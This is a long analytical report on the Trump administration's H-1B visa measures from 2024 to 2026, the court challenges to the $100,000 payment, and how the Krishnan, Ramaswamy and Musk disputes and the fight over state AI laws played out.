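In early 2026, PolitiFact's *Trump administration backtracks on pledge for green cards to student visa holders* rated the promise Trump had made on a podcast "Stalled". It found no tangible progress and several moves in the opposite direction, and the White House did not respond to PolitiFact's questions. In April, Trump reposted a podcast that attacked India and immigrants. The words were someone else's, but the repost was hard to reconcile with his praise for foreign talent.

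### Did he change sides?

Trump's official acts best support the view that he always accepted the H-1B and wanted to reform it. In 2017 he asked for better-paid workers rather than fewer, and even while suspending the visa in 2020 he wrote that such programmes could be useful. The $100,000 payment and wage-weighted selection also favour employers who pay more. Bannon, who had good reason to want Trump on his side, said in January 2025 that Trump "adamantly" disagreed with him about foreign graduates.

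But "we should end it" is a call to abolish the visa, not reform it. Trump's defenders could dismiss the remark as campaign exaggeration and point to his written statement a week earlier, which attacked only the visa's use for cheap labour. They may well be right about what he meant, but restrictionists who voted for him in 2016 had good reason to take the remark literally.

The influence of whoever was nearest to Trump better explains the timing of his statements. He retreated on the day of the Detroit debate, just after winning Sessions's support. He promised green cards while talking to technology investors, and his campaign qualified the promise after restrictionists complained. The day before the New York Post interview, Trump publicly posted what looked like a private message asking Musk when he would next visit Mar-a-Lago (Pellish, 2024, *Trump defends foreign worker visas, siding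 with Musk amid MAGA backlash*). The main exception is the Ingraham interview, in which Trump contradicted a critic of the visa to her face after Musk had left the administration.

There is less evidence that Trump was being ambiguous on purpose. "Both sides of the argument" sounds like an attempt to keep everyone happy, and his transition team did not clarify his views when given the chance. In Detroit he had praised asking for more than you want and then negotiating down, though he was mostly talking about the border wall. But someone trying to avoid offence would be unlikely to have told a Fox News audience that Americans lacked talent. And if he confused the visa for waiters with the visa for engineers, some of the ambiguity was probably carelessness.

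## Which side got its way on visa policy?

The restrictionists got a government that makes it harder to hire foreign workers, though its methods are close to those Musk proposed. Since September 2025, the Trump administration has raised, or tried to raise, the cost of H-1B visas and has given better-paid workers better odds in the lottery. It has not reduced the annual limit of 85,000 new visas. Its most drastic measure, the $100,000 payment, was not in force in late November 2026 because federal judges had ruled against it.

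In December 2024, Loomer wanted fewer H-1B workers and Bannon wanted to deport those already in the country. Krishnan wanted to remove the country caps, and Musk ended up asking for a higher minimum salary and a yearly charge for each visa. Trump made no major change to the H-1B for the first eight months of his term.

### Who had to make the $100,000 payment?

On 19 September 2025 Trump signed a proclamation barring new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employers had paid $100,000. Before that, employers typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 in fees.

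The official text, the Federal Register's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), requires the payment with the petition, which an employer files for a particular worker after winning a place in the lottery. If the worker is not selected, the employer files no petition and owes nothing. Some summaries wrongly describe the payment as a charge for entering the lottery, perhaps because the White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025) said that the requirement for new petitions "includes the 2026 lottery" without explaining the difference between entering the lottery and filing a petition.

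The proclamation was less clear about which workers it covered. One clause applied to H-1B workers entering the country in general, and the next to petitions for people "currently outside the United States". A month later U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides petitions, adopted the narrower reading. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS Announce $100,000 H-1B Fee*, employers had to pay the fee for new workers who were abroad and had no valid H-1B visa, and for some people already in the country, such as those who would have to collect the visa at a consulate.

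Renewals and people who switched to an H-1B without leaving the country were exempt, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could also exempt a worker, a company or a whole industry in the national interest.

The exemption for people already in the country was large, because most new H-1B workers with a master's degree come from American universities. Loomer's first complaint about Krishnan had been that foreign students would take jobs from American ones, but the payment did not apply to those students. It applied to people recruited from abroad, who more often work for the big outsourcing firms where low pay is best documented, so in that respect Trump had chosen his target well. But it also applied to nurses, doctors, teachers and priests.

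A flat charge also adds proportionally more to the cost of low-paid jobs. Spread over six years, $100,000 adds about 10% to the cost of an engineer on $170,000 a year and about 22% for one on $75,000. If the worker leaves after a year, the employer loses most of what it paid for.

### Trump's reasons and his legal authority

In the proclamation, Trump mostly gave the restrictionists' reasons. He wrote that employers had "deliberately exploited" the H-1B to replace Americans with "lower-paid, lower-skilled labor". He cited companies that had laid off thousands of people while winning approval for thousands of H-1B workers, and Americans who had to train their replacements and keep quiet about it to get severance pay. He also cited unemployment rates among recent graduates of 6.1% in computer science and 7.5% in computer engineering.

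Some of this evidence was selective. Trump cited a 2017 study in which American computer scientists would have earned 2.6% to 5.1% more in 2001 if no foreigners had entered the field. The figures match the simulation by Bound and colleagues, but Trump omitted its finding that foreign computer scientists raised total output. The layoffs are suggestive, but the proclamation does not show that H-1B workers took the lost jobs, and a company can cut staff in one department while it is short of them in another.

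Trump's stated aim was closer to Musk's. He wrote that higher costs would deal with abuse while letting companies "hire the best of the best", and he did not propose to close the programme.

Trump relied mainly on section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act for legal authority. It lets a president suspend the entry of foreigners, or impose "any restrictions he may deem to be appropriate", if he finds that their entry would be "detrimental to the interests of the United States". Trump had used the same power to bar H-1B workers in 2020, but using it to charge money was new. The lawsuits were largely about whether a charge counts as a restriction on entry.

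### The payment in court

A nurse recruitment company, unions, schools and religious organisations filed the first lawsuit on 3 October 2025 in California. The Association of American Universities and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, sued in Washington, D.C., later that month. Twenty states with Democratic attorneys general sued in Massachusetts in December.

The government won the first ruling on 23 December 2025, when Judge Beryl Howell in Washington upheld the payment on what she called a "straightforward reading" of the laws on entry (quoted in Miller Mayer's *District Court Rules Against Plaintiffs in $100,000 H-1B Fee Lawsuit*, 2026). The business groups also argued that the agencies had acted arbitrarily, but Howell answered that the agencies "had no other course of action" once the president had given a lawful order, according to K-12 Dive, an education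 news site. The Center for Immigration Studies' *Court Rejects Chamber of Commerce's Bid to Bar $100K H-1B Entry Bar* called her opinion "exceedingly well reasoned".

Two months later the Supreme Court gave the challengers a new argument when it struck down Trump's global tariffs, six to three, because the power to tax belongs to Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Tariff Ruling Undermines $100,000 Trump H-1B Fee, Chamber Says* (2026) reports that the Chamber's lawyer wrote to the appeals court in Washington that the $100,000 payment was also a tax. At the hearing on 9 March, two of the judges seemed uneasy with the government's claim that no court could review the payment, according to Law360's *Chamber of Commerce v. DHS*. AIP's history of the litigation, updated on 23 November, lists no decision from the appeals court.

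The states won in Massachusetts on 8 June 2026. Judge Leo Sorokin ruled that the payment was a tax Congress had never authorised, and set aside the agencies' instructions for collecting it. Four days later he partly suspended his ruling to give the government time to appeal, according to the law firm Fredrikson (2026).

On 24 July the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, refused to suspend the ruling any longer. Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, reports that the three judges thought the government had not shown it was likely to win its appeal. They did not decide the appeal itself. Raymond notes that Democratic presidents had appointed all three judges. But a Democrat, Barack Obama, had also appointed Howell, who ruled for Trump.

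On 18 September 2026, three days before the first proclamation would have expired, Trump signed another that extended the payment until 21 September 2027. Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, pointed out that he was renewing a measure the courts had already blocked.

On 30 September Judge Haywood Gilliam in California ruled against the government on different grounds, without deciding whether the payment was a tax. According to the Justice Action Center, which represents some of the plaintiffs, he found that the agencies had not considered any alternatives or the effect on third parties, and had not asked for public comment before collecting the money. His order leaves both of Trump's proclamations standing but stops the agencies from enforcing them until they follow the proper procedure. DHS has suspended the payment while the cases continue.

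The judges disagreed on two points. Howell treated the payment as a condition that a president may attach to entry, while Sorokin focused on the fact that it raised money. The tariff decision makes Sorokin's view more persuasive than it would have been in December 2025. Howell also thought agencies could not be at fault for obeying a presidential order, whereas Gilliam held them to the usual rules. If Howell is right on the second point, presidents can avoid public comment by putting a new policy in a proclamation.

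### A second six-figure charge

The administration had already begun work on a replacement. On 25 August, DHS published *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), which proposes charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit. This time DHS used the ordinary procedure, in which it publishes a draft, takes comments and then issues a final rule. Comments closed on 24 September, and AIP was still describing the fee as a proposal in late November.

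The two charges cover different people.

| New H-1B worker | $100,000 payment | Proposed $103,265 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery winner living abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign student in the US who wins the lottery | No | Yes |
| Person whom a university recruits from abroad | Yes | No |
| Worker in the US renewing the visa | No | No |

The proposed fee would therefore exempt universities but cover the foreign graduates whom the payment did not. It would be added to all other charges, so if the courts revived the payment, an employer hiring a lottery winner from abroad would owe more than $203,000.

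The legal argument for the fee is also different. Congress lets DHS set immigration fees high enough to recover the "full costs" of its services. The department has long used fees from some applicants to pay for services it provides free to others, such as processing asylum applications. It now argues that it can also charge H-1B employers for immigration work at the Labor, Justice and State departments. AIP calls this interpretation novel and expects lawsuits. Taking comments would answer Gilliam's objection about procedure, but Sorokin's objection would remain unless the courts accept that Congress authorised fees this large.

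The fee would probably raise less than the roughly $8.8 billion a year that 85,000 petitions would bring in, because many employers would stop applying. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Issues Proposed Rule Imposing $103K Fee on Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2026) reports a warning from the Institute for Progress that some of the 85,000 places could go unused. That would give the restrictionists the reduction Loomer wanted without a vote in Congress. Erickson Immigration Group's *DHS Proposes $103,265 Fee for H-1B Cap-Subject Petitions* (2026) reports that DHS estimates a significant economic impact on about 76% of the small organisations that file these petitions.

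### How wage-weighted selection works

In the 2025 proclamation, Trump also told DHS to favour "high-skilled and high-paid" workers. DHS responded with wage-weighted selection, which took effect on 27 February 2026, in time for the March lottery. The Labor Department sets four wage levels for each job and area. A worker whose offered pay reaches Level IV, the highest, gets four entries. Workers at Level III get three, those at Level II get two and those at Level I get one, but each worker can be selected only once.

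Suppose 100 people apply for 30 places. The table shows how many would win on average.

| Wage level | Applicants | Entries each | Winners, old lottery | Winners, weighted lottery | Chance of winning, weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV | 10 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 51% |
| III | 20 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 41% |
| II | 40 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 30% |
| I | 30 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 16% |

In the old lottery, every applicant had a 30% chance. The weighted lottery improves the odds for wage Levels III and IV, almost halves them for Level I and hardly changes them for Level II. Level IV applicants get four times as many entries as Level I applicants but are only about three times as likely to win, because applicants who win early leave the pool, which improves the odds for the rest.

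Estimates for the actual lottery are similar. The law firm Akin Gump put the chances of selection at about 61% for Level IV, 46% for Level III and 31% for Level II, according to Particle.news' *DHS Finalizes Wage-Weighted H-1B Selection for FY 2027*.

The system still does not select the best-paid people, because an experienced worker in a modestly paid job can have more entries than a young engineer who earns twice as much. Recent graduates tend to be at the lower levels, so the rule hurts many of the foreign students who were exempt from the $100,000 payment, including some who might become exceptional later. DHS said it wanted to encourage higher pay "without effectively precluding" beginners, as quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS to Publish Rule for Weighted Selection Process for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2025). A 16% chance is low, but it does not effectively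 preclude them.

Demand had begun to fall before the weighted lottery began. Employers entered about 442,000 people in the lottery for fiscal 2025 and about 336,000 for fiscal 2026, the last random draw. USCIS selected about 120,000 registrations in that draw, more than the annual limit of 85,000, because some winners never file a petition. The first weighted lottery, for jobs starting in October 2026, drew significantly fewer applications again but still filled the annual limit, according to Forum Together's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program*. The $100,000 payment was also in force in March 2026, so the fall cannot be attributed to the weighting alone.

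### Layoffs, spouses and lost jobs

On the day he extended the payment, Trump also ordered federal agencies to look more closely at H-1B employers that had laid off American workers. IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of a Congressional Research Service report, says the agencies must coordinate their reviews of employers that have cut jobs or plan to. The law does not generally stop a company from hiring H-1B workers after layoffs, so these employers may face delay and scrutiny under the order but are not banned from the programme. In January 2025, Sanders had also complained about H-1B employers laying off American workers.

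Other measures affect people who already have the visa. The government has ended automatic extensions of work permits for the spouses of H-1B workers. A $4,000 charge on larger companies staffed mostly by H-1B and L-1 workers now also covers some visa renewals. In October 2026 the government proposed that officials stop deferring to earlier approvals when a worker asks for an extension, according to the Hindi newspaper Deshbandhu (2026). This would most affect Indians waiting for green cards, who have to renew repeatedly.

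The administration has also proposed ending the 60-day grace period in which H-1B workers who lose their jobs can look for another sponsor. This would make workers more afraid of losing their jobs and so more dependent on their employers. Coulter and Bannon had both called H-1B workers "indentured servants", a description the proposal would make more accurate. The proposal suits restrictionists who want fewer foreign workers, but it doesn't address the concerns of those who objected to how employers treat these workers.

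In the 2025 proclamation, Trump also ordered the Labor Department to propose higher prevailing wage levels. The department had not finalized the proposal as of October 2026. It expects the change to cost employers about $1.46 billion in the first year. Of all the measures, this one is the closest to the higher minimum salary that both Musk and Sanders had asked for.

### Green cards

The country caps did not change, and Krishnan's idea of a visa for founders made no visible progress either.

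The main new route to a green card was the Gold Card, which Trump created by an order he signed on the same day as the H-1B proclamation. It offers residence to people who give the government $1 million or whose employers give $2 million. Gold Card holders use places in the existing EB-1 and EB-2 categories, so the card does not raise the annual total of green cards, and Indians still face the caps.

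Foreign graduates have fared worse than Trump's 2024 promise of green cards suggested. Many work after university under Optional Practical Training, often while they wait on the H-1B lottery. The administration was considering a $100,000 fee for that program as well, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026).

### Congress and the states

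Some Republicans wanted to go further than Trump. In November 2025, two days after his interview with Ingraham, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a congresswoman from Georgia, announced a bill to end the H-1B programme, with a temporary exception for up to 10,000 medical workers a year. She left Congress in January 2026. Senator Grassley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, had reintroduced a milder bill in September 2025 to tighten the rules on wages and recruitment. Neither bill has become law.

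States cannot change federal visa rules, but they can decide whom their own institutions hire. In October 2025 Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida's public universities to stop using H-1B visas. In January 2026 Governor Greg Abbott froze new H-1B petitions by Texas state agencies and public universities until the end of May 2027. These orders mostly affect professors, researchers and doctors. Technology companies and outsourcing firms, the subject of the December 2024 dispute, can still hire H-1B workers in both states.

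### What employers did

The proclamation first caused alarm. The government had not yet explained who would have to pay when Microsoft and Amazon told H-1B employees abroad to return before it took effect. But some technology leaders liked the payment. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings called it "a great solution" because it would reserve the visa for very valuable jobs.

No large technology company is a named plaintiff in any of the three main lawsuits, though many belong to the Chamber of Commerce. They had less to lose than the nurses and universities that sued, because they can recruit foreign students already in the country and place other engineers in offices abroad. They may also have wanted to avoid a public fight with Trump.

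Few employers paid the $100,000, according to Raymond. The clearest effect was on employers outside the annual limit, such as universities and research institutes, which were not the ones Bannon and Loomer had complained about. In the first eight months, their new petitions for workers who would collect their visas abroad fell by 91%, according to IANS's summary of the congressional report. Some may have hired foreigners already in the United States instead, so their total hiring probably fell by less.

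The same report found a steep fall in applications from major technology companies. This is a little surprising, because wage-weighted selection should have helped companies that pay well. The technology companies may have been hiring fewer people overall, or recruiting fewer from abroad because of the payment.

### Whose policy was it?

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Who had wanted something like it |
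|---|---|---|
| $100,000 payment | Extended to September 2027, but courts have blocked it | Musk and the restrictionists |
| Wage-weighted selection | In force | Musk and Ramaswamy |
| Higher prevailing wages | Proposed | Musk and Sanders |
| $103,265 fee | Proposed | Musk and the restrictionists |
| Scrutiny after layoffs | Ordered | Restrictionists and Sanders |
| End of the 60-day grace period | Proposed | Restrictionists who want fewer foreign workers |
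| Deporting H-1B workers | Not adopted | Bannon |
| Removing the country caps | No change | Krishnan |
| Green cards for graduates | No progress | Trump and the tech allies |

The $100,000 payment is close to what Musk described on 29 December 2024, when he said it should be "materially more expensive to hire from overseas than domestically". It applied almost entirely to people hired from overseas. But Musk had suggested a yearly cost without giving a figure, and he may not have meant one so high that most employers would refuse to pay it. Spread over six years, the payment comes to nearly $17,000 a year, which a company might pay for an outstanding engineer. Paying it all at once is a much bigger deterrent, especially for a small company.

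Musk also wanted to bring in more of the best engineers, but nothing the government did increased their number. Wage-weighted selection only improves some applicants' chances of getting one of the same 85,000 places. The two sides disagreed over whether the country should admit more skilled foreigners or fewer, and every major H-1B measure either leaves the number unchanged or reduces it. The restrictionists therefore did better overall, though they have not got the abolition or mass deportation that some of them wanted.

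No known document shows that the December row over Krishnan led to any of these measures, and the 2025 proclamation does not mention the row, Krishnan or Musk. Most of the ideas are older. In 2017 Trump asked for H-1B visas to go to the "most-skilled or highest-paid". In January 2021, at the end of his first term, his administration issued final rules to select H-1B workers by wage level and to raise the prevailing wages, but courts struck down both before they took effect. In 2026 the Labor Department proposed almost the same wage percentiles as those in the 2021 rule.

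The people in charge had not changed much either. Trump's 2025 proclamation requires agencies to send their advice on extending the payment through the White House homeland security adviser, Stephen Miller. Sacks had told restrictionists in December 2024 that they could trust Miller with immigration, which proved true for the H-1B.

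## What became of Krishnan and of the alliance between Trump's base and the tech industry?

The campaign against Krishnan's appointment failed, and he worked at the White House from January 2025 until 30 June 2026. Khanna had said the test of Loomer's influence would be whether Krishnan kept the job, and by that test she lost. The alliance between Trump's base and the tech industry also survived, but its members quarrelled again in 2025 over whether states should be allowed to regulate AI.

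### Krishnan's eighteen months in office

Krishnan spent much of his time promoting American AI abroad. In February 2025 he accompanied Vice President JD Vance to an AI summit in Paris. In May he joined a delegation to the Middle East ahead of Trump's visit and discussed American AI exports with Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. He also attended an AI summit in India and a state visit to Britain.

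Krishnan's main domestic work was the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which he wrote with Sacks and Kratsios. They proposed removing rules they thought slowed AI development, helping to finance exports of American AI, and requiring the AI models the government buys to be politically neutral. They also wrote about training Americans for new jobs but did not propose admitting more foreign engineers or researchers. The plan was the obvious place to start if Krishnan had meant to use his position to "unlock skilled immigration".

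Krishnan later helped write Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Trump said that month that without Krishnan, "things on AI would not function well". *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Krishnan helped negotiate an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and Musk's company xAI give the government early access to new AI models. Officials have 30 days to examine a model's abilities and security risks before the company releases it.

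No public statement by Krishnan on immigration during his time in office has turned up. IANS's *Indian-American AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan to Leave White House* (2026) reproduces much of the list of achievements he gave when he announced his departure. It covers the AI Action Plan, partnerships with other countries, the order on state laws and his foreign trips, but not visas or green cards. Sacks's tribute to him covered the same topics. Krishnan may have raised immigration privately, especially after he joined the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy, in 2026. But nothing public contradicts Sacks's promise at Christmas 2024 that Krishnan would have no influence over immigration.

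### Did the controversy drive him out?

Krishnan announced on 6 June 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month. He called the job "the privilege of a lifetime" and said that after a break he would work on "some of the large challenges facing America on AI", such as energy and data centres. He gave no reason for leaving (The Jerusalem Post, *White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave post*).

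None of the reports on his departure connects it with the fight over his appointment. Brady (2026), in *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*, recalled that fight in The American Conservative, a magazine sympathetic to immigration restriction, but did not link it to his exit. The timing also makes a connection unlikely, since the worst of the row had passed almost a year and a half earlier. The reports instead mentioned more recent events. South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) noted that Trump was considering whether the government should buy stakes in AI companies, but did not say that Krishnan had objected.

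Sacks said Krishnan would continue as an outside adviser after leaving, and Krishnan said he planned to build institutions to work on AI problems. He also returned to investing. The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* cites three people familiar with his plans, who said the fund would invest in established AI start-ups. If he advises the government on AI while investing in AI companies, he will have a conflict of interest that critics can object to regardless of where he was born.

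### Ramaswamy leaves DOGE and runs for governor

Ramaswamy suffered more from the argument than Krishnan did. He left DOGE on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. Officially, he left because he planned to run for office, which he could not do while working there. Unnamed people around Trump and Musk told reporters at the time that colleagues had already wanted him out and that his post about "mediocrity" hastened his exit. Both accounts could be true. Trump did not hold the post against him for long, and gave him a "complete and total endorsement" for governor of Ohio (Kasler, 2026, *Trump-backed Ramaswamy wins Ohio governor primary, setting up a competitive Nov. race*).

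In the Republican primary on 5 May 2026, Ramaswamy beat Casey Putsch, a car designer with no political experience, by 82.5% to 17.5%. Putsch had called him an "Indian boy" who "cosplays an American" and posted a video of himself holding a gun and asking whether Ramaswamy wanted to play "Cowboy versus Indians". Nearly 150,000 people voted for Putsch, according to The American Israelite's *Casey Putsch, candidate who asked Grok to praise Hitler, loses*.

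It is hard to know how many of them shared his prejudices. *Anti-woke Vivek Ramaswamy confronts racism in his run for Ohio governor* (2026), an article by Washington Post reporters in The Philadelphia Inquirer, draws on interviews with dozens of conservative voters outside Putsch's events. Most had never heard of Putsch, and those who had often seemed unaware of his most offensive remarks. One Republican woman volunteered that she liked that Ramaswamy was not the typical white candidate.

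The post about mediocrity still bothered some people. Landon Thompson, a 19-year-old Putsch supporter, brought it up at one of Ramaswamy's meetings, along with complaints that Ramaswamy was a Hindu and that people wanted "to bring even more Indians into this country". But Thompson had come from Kentucky, so he probably could not vote in Ohio.

Ramaswamy described far more hostility online than in person. In December 2025 he wrote in The New York Times that his social media feeds were full of slurs and demands that he go back to India, although he was born in Cincinnati. He soon stopped using X and Instagram himself. But he said he had not heard "a single bigoted remark" from voters in a year of touring Ohio. Voters may have been more polite to his face, but the contrast fits the finding that a fairly small number of accounts had great influence online. At a meeting in May he told young Republicans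 that what mattered most to their success was "actually you", not Jews, white people or foreigners. He had made much the same argument against "victimhood" at Christmas 2024.

### Why Ramaswamy lost

On 3 November 2026 Ramaswamy lost to Amy Acton, a Democrat and former state health director, by 52.6% to 44.1%. Trump had won Ohio by 11 points two years earlier.

Most accounts of Ramaswamy's defeat by Amy Acton concentrate on the economy, Trump's unpopularity and a Republican attack advertisement that appeared on 19 October. In it, Acton's estranged mother accused her of dishonesty. The advertisement left out that prosecutors had charged the mother's husband with raping Acton when she was a child. Haley, who had answered Ramaswamy's post on American culture in 2024, was among the Republicans who criticised it. The advertisement cannot fully explain the result, because Acton already led by 50%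 to 44% in an earlier survey cited by Sunny (2026) in *US Midterms*. Skinner (2026), in *Amy Acton beats Vivek Ramaswamy, defying GOP attack ad*, says that frustration over the cost of living had made the race competitive.

*Why Vivek Ramaswamy lost* (Chowdhury, 2026) also blames the loss on a backlash from Trump's movement. Some of the movement's most extreme members did want him to lose. Fuentes urged his followers to back Democrats over several Republicans, including Ramaswamy. A pastor who campaigned with Putsch suggested that their supporters could sit out the November election as a warning to the party.

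Ohio voters chose several other officials on the same ballot, so those results give some idea of how much of Ramaswamy's result was specific to him.

| Office | Republican candidate | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Vivek Ramaswamy | 2,065,047 | Lost by 8.5 points |
| US senator | Jon Husted | 2,104,029 | Lost by 5.3 points |
| Secretary of state | Robert Sprague | 2,155,980 | Lost by 4.0 points |
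| Treasurer | Jay Edwards | 2,261,509 | Lost by 1.6 points |
| Attorney general | Keith Faber | 2,285,707 | Lost by 1.2 points |
| Auditor | Frank LaRose | 2,339,850 | Won by 1.0 point |

Ramaswamy did worse than every other Republican running statewide and won about 220,000 fewer votes than Faber. It was a bad year for the whole party in Ohio, so most of the swing since 2024 was not due to him. The remaining difference could reflect his ancestry, the post, the advertisement or Acton's popularity, but it is impossible to tell from the results how much each mattered. Husted, who is white and had not insulted American culture, got only about 39,000 more votes than Ramaswamy, though he too faced a well-known opponent, the former senator Sherrod Brown.

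Putsch's supporters alone could not have decided the election, which Ramaswamy lost by about 395,000 votes. Nearly 150,000 people voted for Putsch in the primary. Even if all of them had voted for Acton in November, switching them all to Ramaswamy would still have left him almost 100,000 votes short. Prejudice may also have affected people who did not vote in the primary, but there is no good evidence of how many.

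### Musk breaks with Trump and returns

In January 2025 Bannon promised to drive Musk out of Trump's circle before the inauguration. But Musk went on to lead DOGE until the end of May. His quarrel with Trump began a few days after he left and was mainly about money, not visas. Musk called Trump's tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination" because it would increase the national debt. Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, and Musk claimed that Trump would have lost the election without him.

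Some bitterness from the visa row resurfaced during the quarrel. Bannon called on the government to investigate Musk's immigration status and deport him, although Musk had been an American citizen since 2002. In July Musk announced that he would start his own party, the America Party, but it never became a serious rival to the Republicans.

Musk and Trump shook hands in public on 21 September 2025, at a memorial service for the murdered conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Trump had imposed the $100,000 payment on H-1B petitions two days earlier, so the new policy evidently did not prevent their reconciliation. In November Musk attended a White House dinner for the Saudi crown prince. By the following May, Krishnan was making agreements with xAI on the government's behalf. Musk had promised to "go to war" over the H-1B, but he never broke with Trump over it.

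### Loomer and Bannon keep their influence

Loomer had much more success against other officials than against Krishnan. In April 2025 she met Trump in the Oval Office and gave him a list of people she considered disloyal. Soon afterwards he dismissed several National Security Council staff members. Trump denied that she was responsible, but Loomer also claimed credit when he removed the director of the National Security Agency that week. In August the State Department stopped issuing visitor visas to people from Gaza a day after she complained about their arrival.

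These cases suggest why Krishnan survived. Loomer did best when she persuaded Trump that an official was disloyal, or when she asked for something his administration already wanted. Her claim that Krishnan had supported Harris was false, and Sacks defended him. Trump also needed the technology investors' support on AI more than he needed any one member of his security staff.

Bannon had no government job, but he kept a large audience and had allies in Congress. He did not get Musk or Krishnan removed, or persuade Trump to abolish the H-1B visa. He had more success in Congress when he turned his attention to AI.

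### The same quarrel over AI?

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban had strong support among his tech allies, including Sacks and Krishnan's old firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was its main champion in the Senate. Supporters argued that companies could not develop AI quickly while obeying 50 different sets of rules, and that China would benefit from the delay. Krishnan later made similar arguments in public, calling AI "an existential race with China" and warning that state-by-state regulation could hold the country back.

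Bannon opposed the ban, as did Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the bill, but said she would have voted against it had she known it contained the ban. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also asked Congress to remove it. The opponents argued that Congress had passed hardly any AI rules, so blocking state laws would leave children, workers and artists without protection. Some also objected on principle to the federal government overruling the states.

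The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ban on state AI regulation from the budget bill. Even Cruz voted for removal after his compromise with Blackburn collapsed, so Republicans were much less united than the count suggests. Late in the year, supporters of the ban tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Governor DeSantis of Florida was among the Republicans who opposed it.

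Trump then acted without Congress, and on 11 December 2025 he signed the order that Krishnan had helped to write. Brady calls Krishnan's role "instrumental". Because a president cannot repeal state laws, the order directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. The restrictionists had feared that Krishnan would use his position to change immigration policy, but he helped to defeat them on AI instead.

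The two sides on AI were much the same as in the visa dispute. Bannon was on one side both times, and Sacks and Krishnan were on the other. Greene later introduced a bill to end the H-1B, and DeSantis told Florida's public universities to stop using it. Cruz and Musk were exceptions. Cruz had once been close to the restrictionists on visas, and in 2015 he and Sessions proposed a bill to make H-1B workers much more expensive. Musk had differed with many technology investors on AI in 2024, when he supported a California AI safety bill that they opposed.

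Opponents of large technology companies could also join both campaigns without caring much about immigration. Bernie Sanders had criticised the H-1B, and he and every Democratic senator voted to remove the ban on state AI laws. Bannon's complaint that rich newcomers had too much say over Trump's policies applied to both visas and AI. Trump made it harder to hire foreign workers, as the restrictionists wanted, but took the tech allies' side on state AI laws. Most technology investors cared a great deal about AI regulation, so they had a good reason to stay with him even when they disliked his visa policy.

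### Did the online critics speak for Trump's voters?

Krishnan's critics spoke for many Republicans on immigration in general, but probably not on highly skilled workers or on Musk. Poll results depended heavily on the question asked. Three days before Trump named Krishnan, Pew published *Americans lean toward keeping legal immigration steady* (2024), which reported that Americans saw high-skilled workers as a priority. Most Trump supporters in a Pew survey earlier that year wanted to admit more of them. But at the end of December, *Republicans Favor Limiting Legal Immigration, Polls Find* (Draeger, 2024) reported that Republicans tended to want fewer legal immigrants when asked about the total number.

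YouGov (2025) asked about both the total and the H-1B a few days after the row, with a sample of 1,704 adults, according to Mahoning Matters. Quinnipiac University (2025) asked voters about the H-1B later that month, and Napolitan News Service (2025) asked about it after Trump imposed the $100,000 payment.

| Poll | People asked | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2024 | Trump supporters | Admitting more high-skilled immigrants legally | 71% in favour |
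| YouGov, 5–8 January 2025 | Republicans | Level of legal immigration | 41% decrease, 21% reduce to zero |
| YouGov, 5–8 January 2025 | All adults | Number of H-1B visas | 17% increase, 34% keep the same, 27% decrease or end, 22% not sure |
| Quinnipiac, January 2025 | Registered voters | H-1B, described as letting companies hire skilled foreigners "who meet certain requirements" | 70% support, 18% oppose |
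| Napolitan, 22 October 2025 | Republicans, from 1,000 registered voters | Who benefits most from H-1B workers | 42% said US employers |

The first two results are consistent, because a voter can want fewer immigrants overall and a larger share of engineers and doctors among them. Republicans had promised something close to this when they called for "merit-based" immigration.

The wording of the H-1B questions matters too. Quinnipiac's description left out everything that made the visa controversial, such as low pay at outsourcing firms, so it probably produced a more favourable answer than a question about replacing American workers would have. *Visas for Immigrant Workers*, a summary by Stanford's Public Pulse, mentions another 2025 poll in which 59% of registered voters wanted more H-1B visas. YouGov found that only 17% wanted more, but respondents could also say that the number should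 stay the same or that they were unsure, and more than half did so. Many Americans evidently had no strong opinion about the visa, even though people on X had traded insults over it for a fortnight.

Few of these H-1B figures are for Republicans alone, but YouGov reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want fewer H-1B visas. The restrictionists' suspicion of employers was more widely shared. In the Napolitan survey, 42% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats thought American companies gained most from H-1B workers, while only 21% of all voters thought Americans in general gained most.

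Bannon and Loomer disagreed with most Republicans about Musk. In a Quinnipiac University poll a month after the row, 73% of Republicans approved of his prominent role in the administration and 19% disapproved. The poll was taken before his quarrel with Trump, so it is weak evidence of what Republicans thought of him later.

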